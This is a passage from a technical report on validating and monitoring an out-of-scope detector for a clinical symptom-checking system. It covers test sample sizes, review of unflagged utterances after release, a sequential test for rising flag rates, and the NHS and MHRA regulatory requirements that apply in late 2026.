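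No test sentence should appear in the training data, even with different capitalization or punctuation. All utterances from one patient should be in the same set, as should all paraphrases of one sentence. Two clinicians should label the complaints independently, and the developer should set the threshold before the test. If the results lead to changes in the system, the next test needs new utterances, because the developer has seen the old ones.

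The test should also follow each conversation to its end. If the system flags the drooping eyelid, asks the patient to rephrase and then records redness instead, the safeguard has failed even though the detector worked. The final measure is how many unsupported complaints reached a person or led to suitable advice.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a detector catches all 29 near out-of-scope utterances in a test. If its true detection rate were only 90%, this would happen with probability 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. Since that is below 5%, the result supports a claim of "at least 90%" at 95% confidence. Catching 28 out of 28 would not be enough, because the probability would be 0.052, just above the 5% limit.

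For a claimed rate r and no misses, the number of cases must be at least:

n = log(0.05) / log(r)

A claim of "at least 99%" requires 299 detections out of 299. If the detector misses some cases, the test has to be larger:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed for "at least 90%" | For "at least 95%" | For "at least 99%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
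| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good detector can easily fail a test this small. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 out of 29 cases. With 200 cases, the developer can allow up to 12 misses and still support the 90% claim, and the same detector would pass about 80% of the time.

The developer must choose the test size and the permitted number of misses in advance. A detector with a true detection rate of exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-case test once, but a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

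The calculation applies to each group separately, so 200 distant questions provide no evidence for a claim about near complaints. It also assumes that the cases are independent and drawn from the population the claim is about, so results from cataract patients, however many, cannot support a claim about a symptom checker for children.

### Finding misses after release

A clinic has to review a random sample of unflagged utterances as well as flagged ones, because the flagged ones can reveal only false alarms, not the out-of-scope utterances that the system missed.

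Suppose a system processes 10,000 utterances in a month and flags 700, of which reviewers find 450 to be out of scope. The reviewers also read 300 of the 9,300 unflagged utterances and find three more. This suggests that the system missed about 93 out-of-scope utterances and caught 83% of the total. But with only three cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged utterances that are out of scope runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. The true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 63% to 96%.

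Reviewers can find more misses by sampling heavily from utterances with entropy just below the threshold. They must still sample some with very low entropy, because these include the confident errors. The results must then be weighted to account for the unequal sampling.

Hinata's requirements call for retraining at least quarterly, or when live accuracy falls by more than 3%. The clinic can detect such a fall only with enough labelled utterances. If accuracy is normally 95%, a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, as large as the drop the clinic needs to detect. Overall accuracy may also stay high while the system misses rare but urgent complaints. A confirmed miss of that kind should prompt an investigation even if average accuracy has not fallen.

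Retraining may not be the right remedy, since a new speech recogniser or a badly worded question can also cause errors. If the clinic does retrain the classifier, it has to recalibrate the threshold and repeat the tests.

Uncertainty can help detect gradual changes. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested this on Mexican COVID-19 data, using a neural network that the researchers updated with successive quarterly batches. For each training period, they measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and set a threshold at the 95th percentile, which they then applied to data from other periods. Predictions below the threshold were consistently more accurate, and their accuracy barely changed over time. The flagged cases contained most of the errors.

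This supports recording uncertainty on each new batch of data. But the filter's value depends on how many cases it flags, because a threshold that rejects most of a later batch will catch most of its errors anyway. The study also examined changes in patient data over time, not conversations or out-of-scope requests.

### A test for a sustained rise in flags

If a clinic checks its flag rate every day, it will eventually see a high value by chance. Li and colleagues address this in SCOPE with a sequential test, which allows repeated checks without increasing the overall risk of a false alert. The test keeps a running score E, which starts at 1. After each utterance, the system multiplies E by one of two factors:

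- p₁ / b if it flags the utterance
- (1 − p₁) / (1 − b) if it accepts the utterance

Here b is the highest flag rate that counts as normal, and p₁ is a higher rate that the test is designed to detect. The test raises an alert when E reaches 1/α. If the probability of a flag never exceeds b, whatever happened earlier, the chance of ever raising an alert is at most α. This is because, at a flag rate of b, E is multiplied on average by p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1, so it has no tendency to grow.

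Li and colleagues set b to the permitted false-alarm rate plus 1/(M + 1), where M is the number of calibration utterances. They use a 5% limit, p₁ = 0.30 and α = 0.01. With 199 calibration utterances, b is 0.055, so each flag multiplies E by 5.45 and each acceptance by 0.741. The alert level is 100. Here is a short invented run:

| Utterance | Decision | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | 0.74 |
| 2 | accept | 0.55 |
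| 3 | flag | 2.99 |
| 4 | accept | 2.22 |
| 5 | flag | 12.1 |
| 6 | flag | 66.0 |
| 7 | accept | 48.9 |
| 8 | flag | 266 |

The test raises an alert at the eighth utterance, after four flags. With these settings, it detects a flag rate of 30% after roughly 15 utterances. But E tends to shrink when the rate is below about 15%, so the test will usually miss a rise from 5% to 10%. With p₁ set to 0.10, the test would detect that rise after about 290 utterances, but it would take about 32 utterances instead of 15 to detect a rise to 30%.

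A clinic also needs a different baseline. Li and colleagues compare the flag rate with the false-alarm limit for in-scope utterances, but clinical traffic always includes some out-of-scope requests. If these make up 5% of utterances and the system catches 90% of them, it will flag about 9% of traffic even when nothing has changed. A test with b = 0.055 and p₁ = 0.10 would then eventually raise an alert. The clinic should measure its normal flag rate over several weeks and set b slightly above it.

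Another problem is that long quiet periods delay detection. With the original settings and a true flag rate of 5%, E shrinks so much over 1,000 utterances that a later rise to 30% would take nearly 700 more utterances to detect. Restarting the test each week avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alert. With α = 0.01, the clinic could expect at most about one false alert every two years.

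An alert does not show why the flag rate rose. In the Banking77 tests in *SCOPE*, monitoring a Mahalanobis detector produced alerts in 76% of streams of unsupported requests, but also in every stream of paraphrased supported requests. With a linear readout, only 1% of the unsupported streams produced an alert. Li and colleagues ran these tests offline on shuffled data, and they warn that live traffic may change over time or respond to the system's decisions. Above all, the test counts only flags, so if patients begin to report a new complaint that the classifier confidently mislabels, the flag rate may not rise. Reviewers therefore still have to sample unflagged utterances.

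### NHS standards and medical-device rules in late 2026

In England, two clinical risk management standards apply to health IT systems. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, maintain safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the organisations that deploy the systems to assess and manage the risks of using them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* identifies the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018. Both standards concern the process of managing risk, so a developer still has to choose and justify a detection target.

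Official pages differ on the standards' legal force. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls the guidance legally required. The review states more precisely that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers. A developer who wants the NHS to adopt a system should treat both standards as necessary now.

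NHS England also acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. According to its *Clinical Risk Management*, the consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

A system whose intended purpose makes it a medical device must also comply with the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002. A symptom checker that influences diagnosis or treatment may be a medical device, so its developer needs to establish whether it is before release. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) quotes the government's position that manufacturers must document how they meet the essential requirements for the intended use. The government considers that these requirements already cover bias and poor performance in new settings. Many device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard, but under NHS guidance it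 does not replace DCB0129 where both apply.

UK regulation of medical AI is set to change further. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), from the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, accepted all 44 on 6 October. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA has also opened a new phase of its AI Airlock programme, which will focus on monitoring devices after release.

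Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the response makes no immediate legal changes. The government plans to publish a draft implementation plan by the end of 2026 and a full plan by spring 2027, according to *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026).
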